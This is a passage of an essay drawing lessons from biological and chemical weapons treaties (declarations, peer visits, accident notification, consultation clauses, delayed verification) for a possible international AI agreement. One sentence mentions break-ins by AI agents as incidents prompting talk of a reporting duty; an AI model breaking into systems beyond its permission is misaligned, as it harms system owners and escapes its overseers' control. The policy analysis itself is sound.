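Declarations are the easiest place to start, and members of the biological treaty have been making them for nearly four decades. They agreed to report each year on high-security laboratories, defensive programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past offensive work. Fewer than half took part in any year until about 2021. By 2024 about three in five did, roughly the share of Seoul signatories that had published their promised frameworks by the end of 2025.

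Few governments can have skipped the form to hide a weapon. Many have little to report and few officials to report it, and nobody penalises them for sending nothing. A missing form is therefore nearly useless as a warning sign. An AI register would work better if only the few countries and companies with very large data centres had to report, because each missing report would then stand out.

A false declaration can still be useful because it commits a government to a specific story, which a defector or a satellite image may later contradict. Syria's false declaration gave inspectors questions to pursue for over a decade. A developer that had signed a statement about each large training run could not easily claim later to have misunderstood the rule.

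Peer visits can help honest states clear their names. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work with American help. More than twenty experts from 17 countries came and reported favourably on the laboratory's openness. Russia was invited but stayed away. Visits arranged by the host will rarely expose a well-prepared cheat, but they can make false accusations harder to sustain, and such accusations have done the Biological Weapons Convention a lot of harm.

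Governments have sometimes agreed quickly to report accidents. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, they took five months to adopt a treaty obliging members to notify others of accidents whose radiation might cross borders. The Soviet Union had just shown why it was necessary. The break-ins by AI agents have not led governments to agree to a similar duty, although the new American–Chinese incident channel could be the start of one.

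Consultation clauses have a poor record. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and members of the biological treaty met to consider the charge but could not reach a conclusion. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used a consultation clause in the chemical convention to ask Sudan about reports of chemical attacks in its civil war. Sudan replied and talks followed, but in November 2026 Britain was still calling on Sudan to finish investigating itself, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Consultation can clear up a misunderstanding if the governments involved want that, but it cannot establish facts that one of them wants to hide.

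### Whether to wait for verification

If states refuse to adopt a ban until they agree on inspections, they may never adopt it. The chemical weapons convention opened for signature in 1993, more than twenty years after the biological treaty, largely because chemical weapons needed a verification system. If the biological treaty had been delayed until it had inspectors, it would still not exist. Without it, the United States and Britain would have had much weaker grounds for demanding to see Biopreparat's institutes in 1991, and Yeltsin would have had no treaty violation to admit.

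The argument for verification is that an unchecked ban penalises those who comply. Honest developers give up the capability, while cheats keep it and face fewer competitors. The burden also falls unevenly between countries. The same ban would restrain a company in California more than a classified military laboratory, where leaks are less likely. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification, partly because the lack of it undermined the biological weapons treaty.

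How much honest parties lose depends on what they give up. Most members lost nothing by keeping the biological weapons treaty, so they had little reason to wait for verification. The same is probably true of a ban on models that help amateurs make biological weapons. But a company that gave up recursive self-improvement while a rival secretly continued could lose its whole business, so it could reasonably ask for proof that its rivals had stopped before it did.

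The Chemical Weapons Convention let governments commit to a ban before inspections were ready, but did not bind them until inspectors were in place. Governments signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. In between, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained the inspectors. An AI ban could follow the same order, with signatures and public disapproval first and binding limits once the checks worked. But four years is a very long time in AI, and developers would have a strong incentive to finish building whatever the ban would forbid before it took effect.
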